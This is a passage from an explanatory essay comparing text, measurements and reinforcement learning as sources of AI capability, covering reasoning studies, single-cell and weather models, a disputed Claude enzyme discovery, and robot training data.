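Some written solutions also show what a person does when a method fails. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such behavior on models playing Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen-2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2 only about 30%.

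The researchers looked for four habits in the models' attempts: checking results, backtracking when an approach isn't working, setting subgoals and reasoning backwards from the target. Qwen already showed these habits much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. This difference matters because reinforcement learning can't reward backtracking in a model that never does it.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on a small set of Countdown attempts that showed the habits, then applied reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. With meaningless filler of the same length in place of the attempts, Llama scored 30–35%. Attempts that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer helped as much as correct ones.

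They then tried more general text. From a collection of mathematical web pages, they selected one set rich in the four habits and another with few signs of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, but it improved little after training on the same amount of the second. Meta had pretrained Llama-3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, about a million times as many as this added training used.

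Wrong answers did no harm, so the result fits Levine's proposal, that models copy how people think, better than it fits Sutskever's idea that they recover the world from text. The larger Qwen may have passed on some of its own habits when it rewrote the pages, though it rewrote the comparison set as well. The experiment also involved only two small models and one game.

### Whether more explanation teaches more

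If models learn to reason from explanations, they should learn better from text that explains more. Filtering the web is one way to increase the share of such text. The company Hugging Face built the FineWeb-Edu filter by having a language model score a sample of pages, then training a smaller program to score the rest. Training on the best-scoring pages instead of the unfiltered ones raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on a broad set of exam questions and from 46% to 57% on school science. This agrees with Karpathy's remark about educational content, which Willison quotes, though these tests also favour pages that resemble school material.

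Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft went further in 2023 and had GPT-3.5 write textbooks about programming. A small model solved about 12% of a set of programming problems after training on ordinary code, and about 18% after training only on code that a filter had rated as educational. Adding the textbooks raised this to 20%. A larger model improved more, from 29% to 51%, after further training on a small collection of exercises. The exercises asked for short functions, as the test did, so practice on similar tasks seems to have helped more than additional explanation.

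Rewriting a web page can make it clearer without adding much content. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages in several styles, such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. Mixing the rewritten pages with the originals made pretraining about three times as fast. Since the rewritten pages covered the same material, much of the benefit probably came from their clearer form.

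Other results don't fit a simple dose effect. Su and colleagues trained a model only on general web pages from a collection called the Pile. It did better on their tests than a model trained on a mix that ADO chose from all 17 sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. The tests covered many topics and involved little mathematics, so variety may have mattered more than depth of explanation. Like cellular automata, abstract algorithmic data can also help without explaining anything. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that such data improved what models later learned from language, code and mathematics.

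### Putting back the thoughts that writers leave out

Even a good textbook omits most of the thinking behind it. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts that preceded it. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were rare even on mathematical web pages. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) described web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and tried to reconstruct the missing part.

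The researchers started with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, went through the pages a few sentences at a time and wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage. During training, these thoughts came before the passage about half the time and after it otherwise, so TinyLlama learned both to use thoughts when predicting text and to infer thoughts from text.

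Ruan and colleagues compared this with other ways to spend the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training text | Competition mathematics | Grade-school word problems |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| The pages rewritten in other styles | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| The pages rewritten with detailed reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
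| The original pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Rewriting the pages helped about as much as having 17 times as many of them, and writing out more of the reasoning helped considerably more than either. The position of the thoughts also mattered, since accuracy on the word problems fell from 33.6% to 20.2% when the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages.

This is the clearest dose effect so far, but part of it may come from mathematics that GPT-4o-mini learned in training. The same model produced all the rewritten text, but it has more opportunity to add things the original writer didn't know when it is asked for detailed reasoning.

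To reduce its role, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama generate its own thoughts, after some initial training on examples from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage X, the model proposed four possible thoughts and kept one at random, with chances proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

Here Z is a thought. The numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, and the denominator is the probability that it would propose this thought after seeing the passage. For instance, the passage might report that lentils took two hours in La Paz. One thought mentions the altitude. The model gives this thought a probability of 0.02, and then gives the passage a probability of 0.3, which multiply to 0.006. Another thought is that the cook forgot to soak the lentils, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.0015. If the model was equally likely to propose either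 thought, it keeps the first four times as often. (Real probabilities would be far smaller.)

A fresh copy of TinyLlama then trained on the chosen thoughts and generated better ones for the next copy. Scores on competition mathematics rose for at least three rounds. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge therefore can't explain all the improvement, although the process needed examples from GPT-4o-mini to begin. The method favours thoughts that make the passage predictable, whether or not they are true or resemble what the writer was thinking.

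Writing out more of the thinking helped, as the processed-text view predicts, but the size of the gain complicates that view because it suggests that people normally publish little of their thinking. A model trained on ordinary web pages gets many conclusions but fewer examples of how someone reached them.

### Rewards without worked solutions

The rival account is that models learn to reason mainly by trial and error. Its best-known evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. Instead, it used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and for following the required format.

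For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. The training program compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less so.

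R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to over 70% during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew longer and included more checks and changes of approach, although this training gave it no examples of them. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the later R1 model with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

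R1-Zero shows that a pretrained model can get much better at reasoning without a separate stage of imitation. But DeepSeek started from a model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and could solve some of the problems, so the result doesn't show that reasoning can develop without text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the rewards add any new ability in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once.

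The measure can reverse a ranking even with only two problems. For example, the original model might solve each problem on 5% of attempts and, after reinforcement learning, solve the first on 90% of attempts and the second on none. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the original 5%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

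Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the rewards mostly made existing reasoning more likely. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve.

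They limit the conclusion to the methods of the time. Calling a solution "existing" is also generous if it appears only once in several hundred attempts. Making that solution the usual one is a large practical improvement, even if it isn't a new ability.

### Experiments with known training data

Nobody can check everything a commercial model was trained on, so researchers have studied the dispute using models whose whole training they control. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small transformers on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems with worked solutions, each taking between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. (This Yue is a different researcher.) They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every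 step was right.

On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had reported. When training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on these and on problems of 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't produce comparable gains. The two sides may therefore have been testing different kinds of tasks. The web covers ordinary mathematics and programming heavily, so reinforcement learning has less to add there, while artificial tasks can be both new to the model and just easy enough for it to solve sometimes.

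In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the strongest evidence that rewards can produce something new. They invented a language of rules such as "dff can become b" and pretrained a transformer on long chains of single legal changes. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular symbol, and it earned a reward only if the last symbol was right. On harder problems, a solution made of single changes was too long for the 256 tokens the model could write, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a".

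Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it usually solved them within 16 attempts. It had first become better at single changes, then discovered valid shortcuts and reused them on other problems. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because a lucky success can contain an illegal move, which the model then learns to copy. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, where illegal moves are more common, so it makes those moves less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

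The model built these new shortcuts from changes it had already practised, and whether it discovered them depended on how pretraining had combined those changes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the results of reinforcement learning in chess also depended on pretraining. Models with longer pretraining on human games improved faster and ended up better, and the same was true of a language model trained on mathematics. The games gave moves without reasons, but the chess models also trained on artificial explanations before reinforcement learning.

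The length of the reinforcement learning also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught a model to format its answers as required. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy on a measure that was lenient about format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain in reasoning. Studies that stop early may therefore underestimate what rewards can add.

Reinforcement learning can thus create procedures that a pretrained model would almost never produce, but it needs parts to build them from. In large language models, most of those parts came from text, though the amount of text needed for each can be small. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems set in one context, such as a zoo, and added a few very simple problems from another, such as a school. When the second context made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, later reinforcement learning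 didn't help the model reason about it. With 1%, the model learned to solve school problems ten times as long as any in its pretraining data.

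## Scientific papers or measurements as training data for AI in science

Scientific work usually produces both a file of instrument readings and a later paper interpreting them. Developers can train a model on either, so science allows closer comparisons of text and measurements than web pages and film do.

Suppose the climber publishes a short paper on boiling at altitude. It names the two quantities, states that the boiling temperature falls by about one degree for every 300 metres, and has a graph with one point for each of 20 camps. Her files contain 600 readings from each camp, including a small dip one afternoon that she blamed on the sensor and left out of the paper. Falling air pressure before a storm may have caused the dip, but nobody could find that out from the paper.

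### What papers leave out

Timothy Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. In 2021 they reported that the papers described none of the experiments in enough detail to repeat them, so the team had to ask the original researchers. The data needed to calculate effect sizes was public for only four experiments. Some of the missing detail was probably laboratory know-how that researchers could write down but rarely do.

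Failed experiments are often missing from the scientific literature. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits tracked 221 social-science studies. Those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, mainly because researchers rarely wrote up the null results.

A model trained only on successful reactions can't learn which conditions make reactions fail. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on nearly 4,000 reactions from laboratory notebooks, including failed ones. The conditions it recommended for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose by intuition.

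In 2019 Xiwen Jia and colleagues found that 17% of the amines (a family of nitrogen compounds) that chemists used to make a related kind of crystal accounted for 79% of the reported crystals. Jia and colleagues ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that the popular choices were no more likely to succeed. A model trained on the random dataset also made better predictions than one trained on a larger set of experiments that people had selected. Selection here mostly reflected custom and made the data worse, although the processed-text view counts it as work that people have done for the learner.

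### Forecasting results from the literature

Despite these gaps, the literature contains connections that its authors haven't noticed. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word vectors on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials. The program gave each word a list of 200 numbers and adjusted the lists until they were good at predicting which words occur near each other. The researchers then ranked materials by how closely their vectors, v_m, matched the vector for "thermoelectric", v_t:

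similarity = (v_m · v_t) / (‖v_m‖ ‖v_t‖)

A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. A material that no abstract had called thermoelectric could still rank highly if abstracts described its structure or electrical properties in the same words they used for known thermoelectrics.

To test the forecasts, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained on abstracts up to a given year and checked which materials researchers studied afterward. The 50 highest-ranked new materials were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The method would have ranked one of today's best thermoelectrics, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, among its top five candidates four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

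That test measures what scientists chose to study, not what works. In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans improved forecasts of discoveries by up to 400% by also modelling which scientists were in a position to make each connection. Such models therefore partly predict where people will look next. Tshitoyan and colleagues also had some independent support from physical calculations, which put the expected performance of their top ten materials well above average.

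Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested predictions of results more directly in 2024. They took recent neuroscience abstracts and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. The version a language model gave the higher probability counted as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, while guessing would score 50%. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too.

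Later work by the same group suggests that this ability doesn't require broad knowledge. Small models trained from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers also matched the experts, even when all the text was reversed. Reversing a paper preserves the associations between methods and results but destroys the order in which a person would follow the argument, so the models seem to rely on the associations. They may also have learned which kinds of results journals tend to publish, and this test can't distinguish that from knowledge of the brain.

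### Proteins, genomes and weather

Models trained on measurements have produced useful scientific results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, learned from about 170,000 known structures and large databases of sequences. In a 2020 competition its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The structures were processed data rather than raw measurements, because a detector records only patterns of X-rays or electrons, and scientists had spent decades working out the positions of the atoms from those patterns.

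Genome models use something closer to raw data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Researchers can use it to judge a mutation by calculating

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means that the mutation makes the sequence unlike those found in living things, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. The developers reported over 90% accuracy in separating harmful from harmless versions of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

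Nobody had explained BRCA1 to the model, but natural selection had already filtered the DNA it was trained on. Organisms with badly broken genes tend to leave no descendants, so their sequences are rare. This filtering did some of the selecting that writers do for a language model. But the DNA contains no names or explanations, so a doctor who wants to know what BRCA1 does still needs the literature.

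Weather models learn from measurements that people have processed with equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, trained on 39 years of a dataset called ERA5 and beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model's forecast, x_f, with observations, y. In its simplest form, the estimate is

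x = x_f + K(y − x_f)

where K is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable each source is. If the forecast for a valley is 12°C, a thermometer there reads 14°C and K is 0.8, the reanalysis records 13.6°C. Where there is no instrument nearby, the physical model largely fills the gap. GraphCast therefore learned from a complete and physically consistent record that no set of instruments could have supplied.

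In 2024 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces the ERA5 reanalysis, trained an experimental model called GraphDOP on observations alone. According to its developers, GraphDOP made skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. Processing observations with a physical model evidently makes it easier for AI to learn about the weather, but AI can learn a good deal without it.

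### A gene's description or millions of cells

Single-cell biology allows the most direct comparison between text and measurements as training data, because researchers can represent the same gene with either. A single-cell experiment counts the RNA copied from each of about 20,000 genes in each cell to estimate how active each gene is.

Geneformer, a widely used cell model, receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity and has to recover genes that have been hidden or changed. Its first version trained on 27.4 million human cells, according to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that the ranking discards information by playing down the absolute amount of RNA.

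GenePT, which Yiqun Chen and James Zou introduced in 2023, uses no cells in training. *Small, open-source text-embedding models as substitutes to OpenAI models for gene analysis* explains that it takes the standard description of each gene from an American government database and has an OpenAI text model turn it into a vector. One set of GenePT vectors covers 93,800 genes with 1,536 numbers each, according to *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026). To represent a cell, the method averages the vectors, giving more weight to active genes:

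cell vector = Σ (activity of gene g × vector of gene g) / Σ (activity of gene g)

In a developing red blood cell, the haemoglobin genes are extremely active, so the cell's vector lies close to descriptions of carrying oxygen.

Chen and Zou reported that this simple method, GenePT, often matched or beat Geneformer. A broader test by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, was less favourable. They grouped cells by their vectors and scored how well the groups matched experts' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. For cells from the wall of the aorta, GenePT scored 0.50 and scGPT-spatial, a model trained on cells, scored 0.87. For closely related immune cells, GenePT scored 0.21 and scGPT-spatial 0.47. But on bone marrow, another text-based method, scELMo, had the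 highest score of all the models, 0.50, while GenePT scored 0.12.

Measurements usually did better here, probably because experts define most cell types by their patterns of gene activity, and a gene's description is the same in every cell. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still use GenePT's vectors to identify 92% of the aorta cells correctly, compared with 97% for the best models.

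### What happens when a gene changes

Text does better at predicting the results of perturbation experiments, in which biologists switch a gene off or make it more active, then measure how the other genes respond. Such predictions could save a lot of laboratory work.

*Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* compared text with measurements by giving the same simple predictor, called a random forest, vectors from different sources. The scores are correlations between the predicted and measured changes:

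| Experiments | Vectors from cells (scGPT) | Vectors from text (scELMo) |
|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Norman | 0.583 | 0.663 |
| Replogle, blood cancer cells | 0.421 | 0.471 |
| Replogle, retinal cells | 0.635 | 0.651 |

The text vectors did better than scGPT on three of the four datasets, although scGPT had trained on tens of millions of cells. Features from the Gene Ontology, a database in which curators record what each gene does, worked about as well as the text. Both sources draw on the results of earlier experiments, so it may not matter much whether the knowledge comes as sentences or as database entries.

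Chen and colleagues also found that text was competitive. In the Norman data, GenePT predicted the changes in the most affected genes best, with a correlation of 0.74. On the larger Replogle dataset, a model trained on cells did slightly better, at 0.46 compared with 0.45. Their test isolates the contribution of text less well, because the text vectors went through a predictor that already used the Gene Ontology.

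A high rank among these models doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells. The experiments increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs together. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the remaining pairs. The competing method was addition:

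prediction for A and B = result with A + result with B − result with neither

Suppose a third gene normally has an activity of 5 on a logarithmic scale, which rises to 7 with A and 6 with B. The rule adds the two increases, so it predicts 8 with both. Every model made substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs. The rule can't predict cases in which two genes have a surprising joint effect, but none of the models identified those better than a baseline that always predicted no change.

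For genes that hadn't been changed in training, none of the models consistently predicted better than simply using the average response to other changes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave a simple linear model pretrained vectors. Vectors learned from ordinary cells helped little, while those learned from a separate set of perturbation experiments consistently produced the best predictions.

Data from millions of undisturbed cells show which genes are active together, but not which one affects the others. Temperature logs from high camps have a similar problem, because pressure, cold and wind all change together. Perturbation experiments give more direct evidence, and papers and gene descriptions report the conclusions of many of them. That may be why text works relatively well for this task. Nobody has yet tested that explanation by, for example, removing the experimental findings from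 the descriptions.

Other researchers agree that simple methods are hard to beat. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method outperformed the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. But the large models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open.

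### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict measurements extremely well without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Given part of a path it hadn't seen, the model predicted the rest almost perfectly. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation:

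F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, although a model that had already learned the law should need only a few examples. The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best described the predictions across many solar systems. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The same search recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses and positions.

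A planet's path gives almost no information about its mass, since a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two known forces from every system in the formula test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the model's design. The design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the model could use.

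With 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. A simple formula could read the ellipse's dimensions from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly. With only two positions, the same method could read off the force instead. Two are enough because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

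The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun.

So a transformer can represent the force, but its training didn't favor Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses. The model that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for. Every sun in their data also had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how mass affects the force. Newton could also compare the Moon's motion with that of objects falling on Earth, and an ellipse doesn't explain both.

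Newton's law appears many times in language models' training text, but the models don't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

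### A disputed enzyme

When a model has learned from the literature and also searches measurements, it can be hard to tell how much of a discovery depends on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude agents had found the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

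Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Nobody yet knows what this CRISPR-like system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

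Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially his own unpublished finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and later analysed the same experimental data that Anthropic's agents used. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them in training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't been trained on users' conversations, and that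 its biologists had no access to them.

Finding the same result in the same data isn't strong evidence of copying, because two groups can notice the same pattern independently. If the agents had no access to Mestre's work, the match would suggest that they can find things a specialist considers important, though not that they found them first. Without records of Claude's training data and of the agents' search, outsiders can't tell whether the agents found the result independently.

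Even if Anthropic is right, the agents relied on earlier work. Other people had collected the DNA sequences, and Anthropic's biologists chose which enzymes to look for. The raw sequences contained a repeating pattern beside a gene, but nothing in them indicated that it was worth attention. The agent probably recognised it as interesting because biologists have written so much about CRISPR.

### Training on both

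The literature is most useful for questions that resemble past experiments, and for deciding which of thousands of genes or materials to test first. Measurements are better for questions about tomorrow's wind, the shape of a protein or the state of a particular cell, which depend on details nobody writes down. The best measurements for predicting the effect of an intervention come from other interventions.

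Some developers now train one model on both text and measurements. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model*, first trained a model called scKITE to fill in missing gene activity. They then also trained it to write a description of the cells and to list which genes controlled which others. After training, they removed the parts that performed these two tasks, so the finished model needs only measurements.

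Without the additional tasks, the model largely stopped improving after training on half of the 358,134 available profiles. With them, its average score for identifying cell types without further training rose by 64%, to 0.50, compared with 0.43 for scGPT and 0.40 for Geneformer. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the descriptions often include the cell type. The additional tasks also reduced the error by about 20% in predicting the genes most affected by a perturbation, which is harder to explain by the presence of cell types in the descriptions.

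Zhang and colleagues emphasise that scKITE used less than 0.5% as many training samples as earlier models. But each of its samples combines measurements from many cells, so it used more data than that figure suggests. The information about which genes control others also came from a program that analysed the measurements, so text can't account for all of the improvement.

*PertMind* (2026), by contrast, started with a language model and used reinforcement learning on perturbation data to train it to predict whether a gene's activity would go up, go down or stay the same. It then turned the biological descriptions the model wrote into vectors, as GenePT does with descriptions written by people. These vectors were competitive with those from models trained on large collections of cells. They also helped predict how strongly genes would respond, although the training had covered only the direction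 of the change.

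## What each view implies for robots

A cook who writes "pour boiling water over the lentils" leaves out how hard to grip the kettle and how its weight shifts as it empties. Physical skill depends on such details, so the three views of text have sharply different implications for robots.

In the processed-text view, a film of someone pouring has the same drawback as the photograph of the kettle. The learner has to work out which movements matter and what the person was trying to do, so progress should be slow until people add labels, instructions and explanations. In the equal-modality view, films and robot recordings already contain what a learner needs, and training on more of them should bring steady gains. In the limits view, a robot trained on either kind of recording is only copying, and it has to tilt the kettle too fast a few times itself to learn what happens.

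| View | Prediction for physical skill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Processed-text | Slow progress until people add words to the data | A robot trained without any language handles new tasks as well as one trained with it |
| Equal-modality | Steady gains from more video and robot recordings | Results on new tasks level off as the recordings grow |
| Limits | The main gains come from a robot's own trial and error | Practice adds nothing that more demonstrations wouldn't |

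A robot that trained on labelled film and then practised could satisfy all three predictions, so the most useful experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### From words to movements

Text reaches robots mainly through vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network that has already trained on web text and pictures, then train it to imitate demonstrations, in which a person usually steers the robot by remote control. The finished model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions:

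π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, l)

Here oₜ is what the cameras show at time t, l is the instruction, and the a's are the next movements, each a list of numbers for the position and angle of the grippers. Some models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, first write a subtask such as "pick up the kettle" and then use it as their instruction. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al.) compares this to a chain of thought.

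Knowledge of what to do carries over from web data to robots much better than knowledge of how to move. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 could pick up a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer, and it did about three times as well as earlier robot models on such requests. But its developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web data, only new ways to use the movements in its robot demonstrations.

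Kareer and colleagues saw each kind of knowledge fail separately when they gave π0.5 additional training on films of people. When this training covered only choosing subtasks, the robot responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking a bottle that was already on the tray. When it covered only moving the arms, the model kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so. Training both worked best. A policy can also ignore its instructions, as one did in Xie and Alanwar's tests when the layout of the scene had always predicted the task.

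### Touch has no archive

In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that films of people's hands won't teach robots to use their own. Enthusiasts point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks learned from huge datasets with little human guidance. Brooks replies that all three relied on earlier work designed around human perception:

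- Speech systems usually divide sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed so that a distant listener could understand a caller.
- Image systems restore the camera's stream of numbers to a grid, then apply layers modelled on cells in the visual cortex.
- Language models receive pieces of words, and writing was already a technology for sending language to someone in another place and time.

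Nobody has developed comparable ways to capture touch, store it and replay it to someone else. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and takes four times as long.

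Brooks's argument is weaker on network design than on missing data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed that transformers without the brain-inspired layers could perform as well as the best image classifiers if they trained on enough pictures. But no design can recover a grip force that left no trace in the film. The match experiment supports a more modest conclusion than Brooks draws, because the woman eventually lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. She did, however, have a lifetime of experience with touch.

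### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg's *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) compares the data available for robots with the data used to train large vision-language models. Goldberg estimated that the models' data would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. This is the same order of magnitude as the 170,000 years needed to read LeCun's 10 trillion tokens at eight hours a day. He put the largest reported set of robot demonstrations at about one year. If robot data were collected at a rate of one year of data per year, a dataset as large as the models' would take 100,000 years to collect.

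This calculation assumes that:

- an hour of reading is worth an hour of robot movement
- a robot needs as much data as a language model, although it can start from a trained one
- the rate of collection never rises.

The last assumption matters most. If collectors started with one year of data and doubled their collection each year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long either. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting robots recorded 22 years of data in four years, and he recommends using conventional engineering to get robots working so that they can collect more.

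Goldberg is sceptical about the quicker substitutes. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He estimates that YouTube has 35,000 years of video, an eighth of Omdia's figure, but thinks it is extremely difficult to recover exact finger movements from it.

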